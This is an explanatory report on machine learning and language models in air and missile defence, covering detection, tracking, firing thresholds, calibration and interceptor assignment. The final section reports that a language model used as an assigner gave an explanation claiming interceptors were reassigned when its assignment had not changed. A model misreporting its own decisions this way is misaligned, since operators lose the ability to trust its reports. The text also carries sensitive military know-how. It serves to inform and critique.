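# AI in Intercepting Incoming Threats, and the Case for Caution with Military Data

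## How an incoming threat is intercepted

Air and missile defence means detecting and destroying aircraft, drones, rockets and missiles before they reach their targets. Armed forces detect these threats with radars and cameras and destroy them with guns, guided missiles and, increasingly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, small drones that intercept other drones. They have automated parts of this work for about half a century and are now adding machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) and large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots).

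The basic problem has not changed. A person, or software that a person switched on earlier, has to identify an approaching object and decide whether to shoot. There may be one object or hundreds. In the first three weeks of September 2026, Russia launched 2,100 jet-propelled drones (about 100 a day) and 136 missiles at Ukraine, killing 288 people, according to the Ukrainian prime minister's figures in Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems 'talk' on Ukraine's battlefield* (2026).

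### The engagement chain

The engagement chain is the sequence of steps for intercepting a threat: detect, track, identify, assign an interceptor, decide to fire, intercept, and assess the result. Soldiers often call it the kill chain.

A detector takes in raw signals such as radar echoes, heat, sound and camera images, most of which come from waves, hills, rain and birds. It passes on only the signals above a threshold, each with a time, a direction and usually a distance. Raising the threshold filters out more birds but can delay the detection of a small drone until it is close.

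Tracking joins those separate detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. The software predicts where the object should be at the next radar sweep, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new reading:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

The gain is a number between 0 and 1 and is higher when the readings are good. Suppose a drone is closing at 50 metres per second from 20,000 metres and the radar sweeps every two seconds. The software predicts a distance of 19,900 metres at the next sweep. If the radar then reads 19,940 and the gain is 0.5, the new estimate is 19,920. When two objects fly close together, the software can attach a reading to the wrong track, and the error carries into every later step.

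Identification means deciding what the object is and whether it is hostile, friendly or civilian. It uses the track and any other available evidence, such as a coded radio reply from a friendly aircraft, a filed flight plan or a picture, to produce a label, ideally with a confidence level. Assignment pairs launchers with targets, based on the hostile tracks, the places they threaten and the interceptors within reach. The firing decision is whether to launch or hold for each pairing under the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when a crew may shoot). After a launch, the interceptor flies towards a predicted meeting point and corrects its course on the way. Assessment uses what the sensors detect afterwards (debris, an empty patch of sky, a track that is still coming) to determine the result, which is sent back so that the crew can fire again.

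A test in late September 2026 covered most of this chain. At a disused Dutch airbase, the software company Intelic used its program Nexus to combine data from several radars, sensors and cameras and identify a mock target as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone checked the identification with image recognition, a person decided to launch, and an AI-guided drone intercepted the target. Intelic's chief executive, whose company sells the system, told reporters that the process could run without a person. The test showed that the parts can work together, but one staged interception cannot establish the error rate in a crowded sky.

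### How much time there is

The time available is the distance at first detection divided by the object's speed. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, first detected at 20 kilometres, arrives in 400 seconds. A sea-skimming missile at 300 metres per second, first detected at 27 kilometres, arrives in 90 seconds.

A stronger radar would not lengthen those 90 seconds, because the curve of the Earth limits its line of sight. That line of sight in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres. For an antenna 19 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it, the distance is about 27 kilometres. Only a higher sensor, such as one on an aircraft, would give more warning.

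The crew has less than the full 90 seconds to act. If an interceptor averages 600 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, the last useful launch comes 65 seconds after detection, because the missile crosses that line at 73 seconds and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to get there. If the captain wants to check whether the first shot worked before firing a second, and the check takes 5 seconds, the first launch has to come by second 45. Detection, tracking, identification, assignment and the decision then have to fit into half of the 90 seconds. Against the slow drone, the same calculation gives the crew more than four and a half minutes. Intelic's chief executive said the decision window for the jet-propelled drones now flying over Ukraine is sometimes only a few seconds.

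An intercontinental missile gives defenders more time. A 10,000-kilometre flight at an average of about 6 kilometres per second lasts roughly 28 minutes, though the duration varies with range and trajectory. Defenders lose some of that time confirming the launch and waiting for the missile to come within reach of radars and interceptors.

People can use up the short time available to intercept a missile just by talking to each other. In May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. According to a timeline on the naval history blog Station HYPO, the first missile left the aircraft at 21:07, 22.5 nautical miles away and two minutes from impact. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant ship. At 21:08 the officer in charge of the ship's weapons gave permission to put its last-ditch gun on standby. At 21:09 the lookout reported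 a missile, but nobody relayed the report to that officer, and the missile hit seconds later.

Intelic is a vendor, but its claim that replacing human messages with automatic ones saves minutes has some support. Military Times reported that Ukrainian units still sometimes pass operational decisions through chat apps and phone calls. In an older article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne called more automation "essential to shorten reaction time" against sea-skimming missiles near land.

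### Automatic firing came before machine learning

The gun on the Stark was a Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre cannon that serves as a ship's last layer of defence. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the Navy first installed Phalanx on a ship in 1980, and the weapon searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a threat by itself, then assesses whether it destroyed the target. A single mount therefore handles nearly the whole engagement chain. The Federation of American Scientists adds that it does so without help from the ship's other systems.

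The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the Phalanx gun a range of 5 kilometres down to 300 metres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses that distance in under 16 seconds, and a 500-round burst at 4,500 rounds per minute takes almost 7 of them. Nobody can usefully approve each shot in that time, so the gun is designed to fire without that approval. Its radar follows both the missile and the gun's bullets, and the software keeps shifting the aim to close the gap between them, none of which requires learning from data.

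Larger systems extend the same idea. Aegis, the US Navy's main shipboard combat system, lets a crew set conditions in advance, such as speed, height and heading, and choose whether a matching track should raise an alert or trigger a missile. Patriot, a US ground-based missile system, also has an automatic mode. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) uses it as the example of a long-range air defence with autonomous functions. Israel's Iron Dome, built against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and normally doesn't fire at one heading for empty ground. The core calculation is school physics. Without air resistance, a rocket 3,000 metres up, falling at 100 metres per second and moving forward at 250, would land about 16.6 seconds later and 4.1 kilometres further on. The real software has to allow for drag and tracking errors.

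These weapons caused little controversy for decades. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that early air defences such as Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* says that most of the older systems were defensive, often stationary with their operators beside them, and built to react to a fixed and narrow type of target. A gun that fires only at small, fast objects diving at its own ship has few chances to hit the wrong thing, but a system that applies the same logic across a whole region with airliners in it has many more.

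### Three technologies under one name

"AI" in this field can mean at least three different technologies, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for military systems in general and argues for dropping the word from the debate as far as possible. Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, is an example of the problem. Briefing slides described in Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) included plans for an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what that would mean in practice.

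Fixed rules are instructions that engineers write by hand. They suit tracking, impact prediction, guidance and the conditions for automatic fire, where physics or standing orders determine the answer. Much of assignment also relies on conventional mathematics. Engineers can read a rule and test it at the limits of the conditions it covers, but it can fail in cases they did not foresee, such as a drone that flies as slowly as a large bird.

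In machine-learned recognition, a training program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model gives the right label for most of a set of labelled examples. This suits steps where nobody can write down the rule, such as picking a small drone out of clutter, identifying it from a picture, telling a warhead from a decoy, or judging damage afterwards. It can also steer an interceptor in its last seconds. How well the model performs depends on the examples. Wood and colleagues point to a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers advertise training on more than 800,000 image frames, and calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary more than continuous footage does. Still, a large number of images is little evidence of good training data unless we also know how many kinds of weather, background and target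 they show.

Large language models produce text by predicting what comes next. Companies advertise them for briefings, draft reports and plain-language questions to a database, so they fit most naturally before an attack, when staff are reading intelligence, and after it, when staff are writing up what happened. They are a slow and less predictable way to process a radar track, which is a stream of numbers that needs a repeatable answer in a fraction of a second.

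Autonomy is separate from AI. The original Phalanx selected and fired at targets by itself, but it contained no AI under the definition Wood and colleagues adopt, which includes learning from data. An image-recognition model that only labels pictures for an analyst is AI, but it does not fire at anything.

### In, on and out of the loop

A system's autonomy depends on the person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system fires by itself and nobody can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses similar categories to describe US policy.

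A decision-support system recommends or ranks actions but does not carry them out. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, whether or not someone is supervising it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) waives its extra senior review of autonomous weapons for supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks.

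The same machine can move between these categories without a hardware change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. Anduril markets it as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still makes the final decision on each target.

If the operator does nothing because they are distracted or overloaded, a system with a person "in the loop" does not fire, while one with a person "on the loop" does. At a missile-defence symposium in August 2025, Dan Wald of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton said he wanted to move fire control from "in" to "on" the loop and cut the people needed from a dozen to "two men in a can", Defense One reported. A dozen people probably could not approve each shot in time against hundreds of missiles at once, but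 two people probably could not catch one bad shot among hundreds either.

### Why governments hesitate

Mistakenly firing on a friendly aircraft takes seconds and can kill everyone on board. US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, and a software fault can recur in every battery that runs the same version. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that a faster tempo also leaves less time for deliberation, until the operator's choice depends largely on what the software ranked and displayed. Their essay includes no experiment, but people building military AI have also raised concerns. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible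 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and "risks" is a vague term. Outsiders can rarely find out more, because the data needed to train or check an interception system (the radar signatures of friendly aircraft, the limits of each sensor, the records of past engagements) is largely secret. An enemy who obtained this data could learn how to evade interception.

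## How AI identifies an incoming object, and when that is certain enough to fire

Identification software uses sensor data to estimate the probability that a track is hostile. Somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before a launcher fires. That threshold depends on how much harm would come from firing at something that isn't hostile, and how much from letting a real threat through.

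### Fusing several sensors into one track

Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors, such as radars and cameras, into one track. A radar measures distance well but direction less well, while a camera gives a precise direction but, by itself, no distance. At 10 kilometres, a radar with a one-degree error in direction can misplace a drone sideways by about 175 metres. A camera accurate to a twentieth of a degree reduces that error to about 9 metres.

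The software first has to work out whether two sensors are looking at the same object. Suppose radar A puts a drone at 10,000 metres, with a typical error of 20 metres, and radar B puts one in the same direction at 10,060 metres, with a typical error of 40. The typical error of the gap between them is √(20² + 40²), or about 45 metres. A 60-metre gap is therefore unremarkable, and the software assumes a single drone. A 300-metre gap would be almost seven times the typical error and would point to two. Having settled on one drone, the software averages the readings, weighting each by one over the square of its error:

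fused distance = (10,000/20² + 10,060/40²) ÷ (1/20² + 1/40²) = 10,012 metres

Radar A's measurement gets four times the weight of radar B's, and the combined error is about 18 metres, smaller than either radar's alone. That figure holds only if the radars' errors are independent. If both err for the same reason, averaging keeps the mistake and makes the result look more certain than it is. The radars' clocks must also agree. If they differ by half a second, a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears in two places 150 metres apart, and the software may track a second missile that doesn't exist.

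Several radars can also help expose false echoes that an enemy transmits. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey, explains that a real object appears at different distances and speeds to receivers in different places, while a false one may look the same to all of them.

### From a track to an identity

The track already includes an object's speed and path, which rule out many possibilities. For example, an object moving at 300 metres per second can't be a bird. A coded transponder reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and crews forget to switch them on. Suppose hostile aircraft never reply, 5% of all other aircraft also fail to reply, and one aircraft in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000 aircraft, 100 hostile ones and 495 others would be silent, so a silent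 aircraft would be hostile only about 17% of the time.

The strength of a radar echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how much of the radar's energy it reflects back. Moving parts also shift the echo's frequency, by up to 2 × speed ÷ wavelength. With a 3-centimetre wave, a propeller tip moving at 100 metres per second shifts it by up to about 6,700 hertz, and a wing beating at 3 metres per second by up to about 200. *Micro-UAV Detection and Classification from RF Fingerprints Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2019) describes how recognition models use this difference to tell small drones from birds. It also says that many small drones reflect too little for conventional radars to detect, and gives this as the reason the White House's radar missed one that flew over the fence and crashed on the lawn.

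A camera image can identify an object that radar cannot, if the view is clear and the object fills enough pixels. A machine-learning model can use any of these measurements to assign a probability to each type of object it was trained to recognize.

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, tested such a system for fighter pilots. It sorts objects into eight types, including airliners, bombers, air-to-air missiles and small drones, based on their motion and radar cross-section. It makes an estimate from each second of data and keeps updating it, so the pilot doesn't have to wait for a long recording. Each estimate draws on three learned models, which individually were right 81%, 76% and 74% of the time. The combined system was right 88% of the time.

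A standard method for combining the models' outputs, Dempster's rule, keeps only the possibilities the models share. If one model gives 90% to "bomber" and 10% to "drone", while another gives 90% to "airliner" and 10% to "drone", the rule concludes with complete certainty that the object is a drone, even though both models gave that only 10%. Bhutia and colleagues instead assign the conflicting belief to a set of candidate types, so that the system can report that the object is one of them and wait for more data.

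Their results come from simulated flights, 500 for each type, because real combat data is secret and hard to collect. The models did poorly at telling bombers from airliners, which had similar motion and radar cross-sections. The simulation caused some of that similarity by limiting both to 75–105 metres per second, which is near an airliner's landing speed and less than half its cruising speed.

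The system also classified objects as hostile, suspicious or non-hostile with 93% accuracy. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation labelled a stretch of flight as an attack if the object was pointing at the pilot's aircraft and getting closer, and the system's rules check for the same two things. An airliner on a crossing route could meet both conditions.

### Warheads, decoys and closely spaced objects

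Discrimination, which means telling a real warhead or attacking drone from decoys and debris, is hardest in space. Because there is almost no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, a balloon and a warhead released together stay on the same path. A North Korean missile aimed at the continental United States would spend 20 to 30 minutes in this part of its flight, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). Air resistance separates the balloon from the warhead when they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then less than a minute is left. Even an attacker who uses no decoys sends debris along with the warhead, such as the spent final stage of the rocket.

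Before a model can identify objects that fly close together, the radar has to separate them, which is difficult. A radar can separate two objects along its line of sight only if they are at least c ÷ 2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in the pulse. That distance is 15 metres for a bandwidth of 10 megahertz and 15 centimetres for 1 gigahertz, and objects any closer merge into one echo. Separation is much coarser across the line of sight, since a one-degree beam is 17 kilometres wide at a range of 1,000 kilometres. If software mixes up the tracks of two nearby objects, it can send the interceptor after the wrong one.

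The US Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which the U.S. Space Force accepted for operations in December 2025, uses S-band radio frequencies for cost reasons. The higher-frequency X-band could give about three times better range resolution, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). Interceptors carry their own heat sensors, but the American Physical Society says these show the warhead and the objects traveling with it only as points until a few seconds before impact.

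The US Missile Defense Agency is using machine learning to improve how its existing early-warning radars classify objects. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* describes software with 37 algorithms that needs no new radar hardware. The agency wants the next version to let its staff update the database of known threats without the developer's help.

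Machine learning can pick up differences that are too faint or complicated for hand-written rules, but it cannot use a difference that the sensors did not measure. If nine decoys and one warhead all return the same signals, the best possible model gives each object a 10% chance of being the warhead, so the defenders have to shoot at all ten. The American Physical Society expects the United States to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. With 44 interceptors, the country would run out after 8 to 11 objects.

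JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, was similarly pessimistic in 2010. It argued that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill can in principle field countermeasures that the defender cannot afford to match, according to a summary reported in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* (Aftergood, 2016).

Flight tests have not refuted this. The American Physical Society reports that when past tests of the main US homeland defense system included decoys, testers made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, was slightly more positive for fiscal year 2025. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)* credits the system with being able to stop a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures", but says tests have covered too narrow a range of realistic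 ones.

### What the Pentagon asked for in September 2026

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. It would combine video, satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. The unit said it wants the software because this information is scattered across many sources and existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Wants AI System to Understand and Predict Space Threats*.

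The software must show or pass on new data within five seconds, and preferably within two, Military Times reported. Each alert must include a confidence score and work at three levels of automation, which the solicitation calls "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In the automated version, alerts go straight to other machines that help direct operations. The scores could therefore feed into systems that fire, though the software would not fire anything itself.

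Five seconds is a small part of an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. Against a jet-propelled drone it could be the whole decision window.

Vendors also have to show that the software copes with degraded data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). They will demonstrate it in an unclassified test environment, which makes it easier for companies to take part but excludes the secret data the finished tool would use. Military Times and ExecutiveGov give exact figures for delay and data volume but none for accuracy. Military Times says only that vendors should show "significant" improvements over existing systems. A fast alert with a confidence score is useful only if the crew knows how reliable the score is.

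### Why an accurate model can be wrong half the time

Suppose a defended region has 1,000 tracks and 10 of them are hostile, a base rate of 1%. The model catches 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average it raises 9.9 correct alarms (99% of 10) and 9.9 false ones (1% of 990), so only half of its alarms are correct.

The same model does much better or worse as the base rate changes:

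| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |

A warship's automatic gun usually faces the conditions near the bottom of this table, while air defences over land usually face those nearer the top, where a few hostile tracks appear among many harmless ones. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, wants AI used in those conditions too. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, he told a symposium in August 2025 that future defences should identify drones and missiles accurately enough to destroy them without involving a person. His reason was that swarms will soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences.

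If 1% of objects are threats, making 99% of alarms correct would mean cutting false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless objects to about 1 in 10,000. A second, equally good check on each alarm could do this, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two models trained on the same images would probably make many of the same mistakes.

### The firing threshold

Whether to fire at an object with a 50% chance of being hostile depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, C_miss the harm from letting a hostile object through, and C_false the harm from destroying a harmless one. Assume for now that an interceptor always hits and costs nothing.

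Firing does harm only if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire does harm only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrongful shootdown is 10 times as bad as a miss, the threshold for firing is 10/11, or about 0.91. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrongful shootdown, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09.

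A crewed aircraft is usually close to the first case. Shooting down an airliner by mistake can kill hundreds of people, and shooting down a friendly jet kills its crew. A small drone flying towards a barracks is closer to the second, since a mistake might destroy a hobbyist's drone or one of the army's own, while a miss could kill the soldiers inside. A 50% alarm would therefore justify firing at the small drone but not at the aircraft. If there is a real chance that a blip labelled "drone" is a light aircraft, the expected harm from a false shot has to include the deaths of the people on board.

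The threshold can also change for the same type of object, depending on the harm that firing or holding fire could do. A crewed bomber approaching a city in wartime could do so much damage that the threshold falls well below 0.91. Shooting at a drone over a crowded street calls for a higher threshold because falling debris could hurt people. A model cannot learn from radar data how much weight to give these harms. Commanders and governments have to decide that, and a threshold set in the software years ago may no longer reflect what they would choose.

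Interceptors cost money and sometimes miss. If each shot costs c and hits with probability q, the threshold for firing rises to (C_false + c/q) / (C_false + C_miss). With C_false at 1, C_miss at 10, c at 1 and a 50% chance of hitting, it rises from 0.09 to 0.27. A crew can also wait for more data, which is worthwhile if the next few seconds could change the decision and a later shot could still reach the target. Against a sea-skimming missile, waiting can leave no time to fire.

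### How identification fails

The threshold works only if p is close to the true probability. Engineers call a model calibrated if its scores match how often objects are actually hostile, so about 90% of the objects it scores at 0.9 should be hostile. Suppose an overconfident model gives an object 0.95 when only 70% of such objects are hostile. With a threshold of 0.91, the system fires. If a miss counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful shootdown as 10, the expected harm is 3 units from firing and 0.7 from holding fire, so the inflated score makes the expected harm about four times as large.

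A model can be perfectly calibrated in testing and still give misleading scores in use. Suppose half the objects in the test were hostile, and 99% of those the model scored at 0.99 were hostile. In a sky where only 1% of tracks are hostile, only about half the objects with that score would be. Engineers can correct for this with simple arithmetic if they know the new share of hostile tracks, but that share may change overnight when a war starts. The test set used by Bhutia and colleagues has the same limitation because it contained equal numbers of each type, while real airspace has far more airliners than air-to-air missiles.

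Weather, terrain and the radar's own settings can also differ from those in the training data. A model trained on radar data of drones over dry fields may struggle over a rough sea. Crews may not notice, because nobody is labelling the new echoes to show what they really are. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tries to estimate a learned detector's performance without such labels. If an estimate is based on the model's own scores, a model that is confidently wrong can appear to be performing well.

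The detector in that paper divides all of its probability among the types on its list and background clutter, so it has to label a new kind of missile as something else, perhaps with high confidence. DOT&E warns that adversaries develop new threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency builds test targets and simulations of them. Models trained on those simulations would also fall behind. An "unknown" label helps only if the crew has time to deal with the objects that receive it.

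Enemies also look for these weaknesses. They can disguise a hostile object, add decoys or create false echoes, and they may try to corrupt a model's training data. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how the model will perform in such cases, because the attacker picks the conditions in which it does worst.

Few accuracy figures are available to outsiders. Bhutia and colleagues found no public benchmark for recognising military aircraft from their motion, so researchers build their own datasets and cannot compare results directly. DOT&E lists a 2025 test of the Missile Defense Agency's new recognition software at a radar in Alaska but gives no result, and it puts further detail on missile defence in a classified report. Secrecy also limits official testers. Ukraine has used Patriot batteries in combat for years, but DOT&E says it does not have access to the US Army's data on their performance.

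## How AI assigns interceptors to threats

When several hostile tracks have passed the firing threshold, the defender must decide which interceptor to fire at which threat. This is easy with interceptors to spare, but gets difficult when a raid is large or each launcher can reach only some of the threats. Researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have worked on it since the 1950s, so many of the methods are older than modern machine learning.

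### The assignment formula

The usual aim is to minimise the harm expected from threats that get through. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, express this as:

minimise Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

Here j stands for a threat and i for a type of interceptor. V_j is the harm threat j would do if it got through, p_ij is the probability that one interceptor of type i destroys it, and x_ij is how many of that type the defenders send against it. A single shot fails with probability 1 − p_ij. Π multiplies these probabilities for all the shots at a threat, which gives the probability that it survives, and Σ adds up the expected harm from all the threats. Each x_ij must be a whole number, and the defenders cannot send more interceptors of any type than they have.

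Suppose three identical interceptors face two threats, worth 10 and 4 units of harm, and each shot succeeds with probability 0.7. Sending two at the first threat and one at the second leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1, the lowest of the four possible splits:

| Sent at first threat | Sent at second threat | Expected loss | Expected loss if the first is a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
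| 3 | 0 | 4.27 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.108 | 0.108 |

A commander may have goals other than minimizing expected loss. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) describes models that add a cost for each interceptor or limit the chance that a particular threat survives. If the first threat were heading for a hospital and the commander allowed it at most a 5% chance of getting through, all three interceptors would have to be assigned to it, because two would leave a 9% chance. The expected loss would then double to 4.27. The cost term matters when another wave may follow. In the example, the third interceptor reduces the expected loss from 4.2 to 2.1, so firing it makes sense only if keeping it for later is worth less than 2.1.

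### When the identification is wrong

The last column of the table shows what happens if the first threat was a harmless decoy. Software that mistakes the decoy for a real threat still sends two interceptors at it and one at the real threat, leaving an expected loss of 1.2. Sending all three at the real threat would have left 0.108. The optimisation is correct, but it started from a wrong value for V_j, so a better optimiser would make the same mistake.

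Using the probability that an object is a decoy, instead of a yes-or-no label, reduces the harm from such errors. If the first object has a 50% chance of being a decoy, its expected harm is 5. It should still get two interceptors if that chance is at most 60%, and one if it is between 60% and about 96%. This depends on the probabilities being accurate. If an overconfident model outputs a 97% chance of a decoy when the true figure is 70%, the software assigns the object no interceptors, and the expected loss is 3.1 instead of 1.3.

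### Firing two at once, or firing one and checking

If each interceptor has a 0.7 probability of destroying its target, firing two at the same threat together, a salvo, destroys it with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. In shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires one interceptor, checks the result and fires a second only if the first missed. This has the same probability of success, 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, but uses an average of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 interceptors instead of two. (Norkin's formula for this average gives 1.12 because it omits the interceptors used when every shot misses.) Against 100 threats, shoot-look-shoot would save about 70 interceptors, and about nine threats would get through with either method.

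Shoot-look-shoot has to start earlier than a salvo because the first interceptor must reach the threat, and the crew must assess the result, while a second shot is still possible. Against the sea-skimming missile described earlier, the crew can fire a salvo as late as 65 seconds after detection but must start shoot-look-shoot within 45 seconds. If the crew needs 50 seconds to identify the missile, it can still fire a salvo, but it is too late for shoot-look-shoot.

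The assessment also has to be accurate. If it mistakes one miss in five for a hit, the crew doesn't fire the second shot in those cases, and the probability of success falls from 0.91 to about 0.87. If it mistakes one hit in five for a miss, the average number of interceptors used rises from 1.3 to 1.44. A salvo avoids both errors, but its 0.91 probability of success assumes that the two shots succeed or fail independently. Two interceptors following the same wrong track will probably both miss.

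In a raid, crews may fire at several threats before they learn which shots worked. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models this as a series of rounds with an assessment at the end of each. Dividing the shots evenly among the surviving threats was the best possible policy when all the threats were equally hard to hit, and it often did well when they weren't. An even split is useful because it doesn't require an estimate of each p_ij, which defenders may not have for a new type of missile. However, the model can't help a commander decide which city to protect first or how many interceptors to save, because it treats all threats as equally important and requires the defenders to use every shot available in each round.

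### Optimisers, heuristics and learned policies

A computer can check every way of assigning three interceptors to two threats, but with 20 different interceptors and 20 threats there are 20²⁰ assignments, or about 10²⁶. Checking a billion of them per second would take more than three billion years. The software also can't choose each pairing separately, because the benefit of a second shot depends on whether another interceptor is already going to the same threat. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

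Exact optimisers avoid checking every assignment by ruling out whole groups at once. They calculate the best result that any assignment in a group could achieve, and discard the group if they have already found something better. In 2003 Ahuja and colleagues wrote that no exact method could solve even a problem with 20 weapons and 20 targets, and they presented methods that solved some with 80 of each. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (2025), Bertsimas and Paskov report solving problems with 10,000 of each on a laptop, and taking seconds to solve problems that used to take hours.

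In *Distributed Marginal Return*, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) nevertheless call exact methods impractical for large real-world problems. Bertsimas and Paskov's result weakens that objection when one computer has all the data and the data doesn't change. In a real raid, however, the data changes as new tracks appear and launchers run out of missiles, and failed radio links can keep any one computer from having all of it.

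Heuristics are faster methods that usually give good answers but don't guarantee the best one. A greedy heuristic places one interceptor at a time wherever it reduces the expected loss most. In the example above, the first goes to the larger threat (a reduction of 7), the second to the smaller one (2.8) and the third to the larger one again (2.1), which gives the best split.

Greedy choices can go wrong when the interceptors differ. Suppose a long-range missile has a 90% chance of stopping a threat worth 10 and an 80% chance of stopping one worth 9, while a short-range missile has an 80% chance against the first threat and a 10% chance against the second. The greedy method sends the long-range missile at the first threat, which leaves the short-range missile for the second. The expected loss is 9.1, and swapping the two missiles would reduce it to 3.8. More elaborate heuristics, such as genetic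 algorithms, can find swaps like this one by repeatedly changing and combining whole assignments.

Launchers can also divide threats among themselves without a central computer. In an auction method, each launcher calculates how much its interceptor would reduce the expected loss, sends that figure to its neighbours as a bid, and lets a launcher with a higher bid take the threat. Mammadov and colleagues designed their version to send few messages, because radio transmissions can reveal a launcher's position. The defence keeps working if an enemy destroys the command post, though launchers that have lost contact with each other may fire at the same threat.

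A learned policy is a machine-learning model trained in advance to choose assignments, either by trial and error in simulated attacks (reinforcement learning) or by imitating an optimiser. Most of the computation happens during training, so the policy can respond quickly in a raid. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) say in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* that these models need a lot of training data and are hard to interpret, which limits their use where safety is critical. A policy could also fail against a kind of raid that was missing from its training. An optimiser doesn't depend on training data, but it still needs correct values for V_j and p_ij.

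### Language models as the assigner

Autenrieb and Ostermann of the German Aerospace Center tested whether a general-purpose language model could assign interceptors to targets. Their November 2025 study simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten targets on a two-dimensional map. At each decision point, a program wrote out the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and site priorities as text and sent them to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model returned ten numbers, one target for each interceptor. Other software checked the output and queried the model again if it was malformed, with a conventional optimiser as the fallback. A standard guidance formula steered the interceptors between decisions.

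The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 seconds. The paper says that conventional optimisers and auctions performed at a "similar or comparable" level but gives no figures for them.

This is weak evidence that the language model chose good assignments. The listed procedure gets its first assignment from the Hungarian algorithm, an exact method for matching interceptors and targets one to one, and the prompt instructed the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. A program that repeated the previous assignment might have done just as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann also claim that the model makes its decisions easier to interpret. But in their example of a possible reply, the assignment is identical to the previous one while the explanation describes two interceptors as reassigned, so an operator who read only the explanation would believe the assignment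 had changed.

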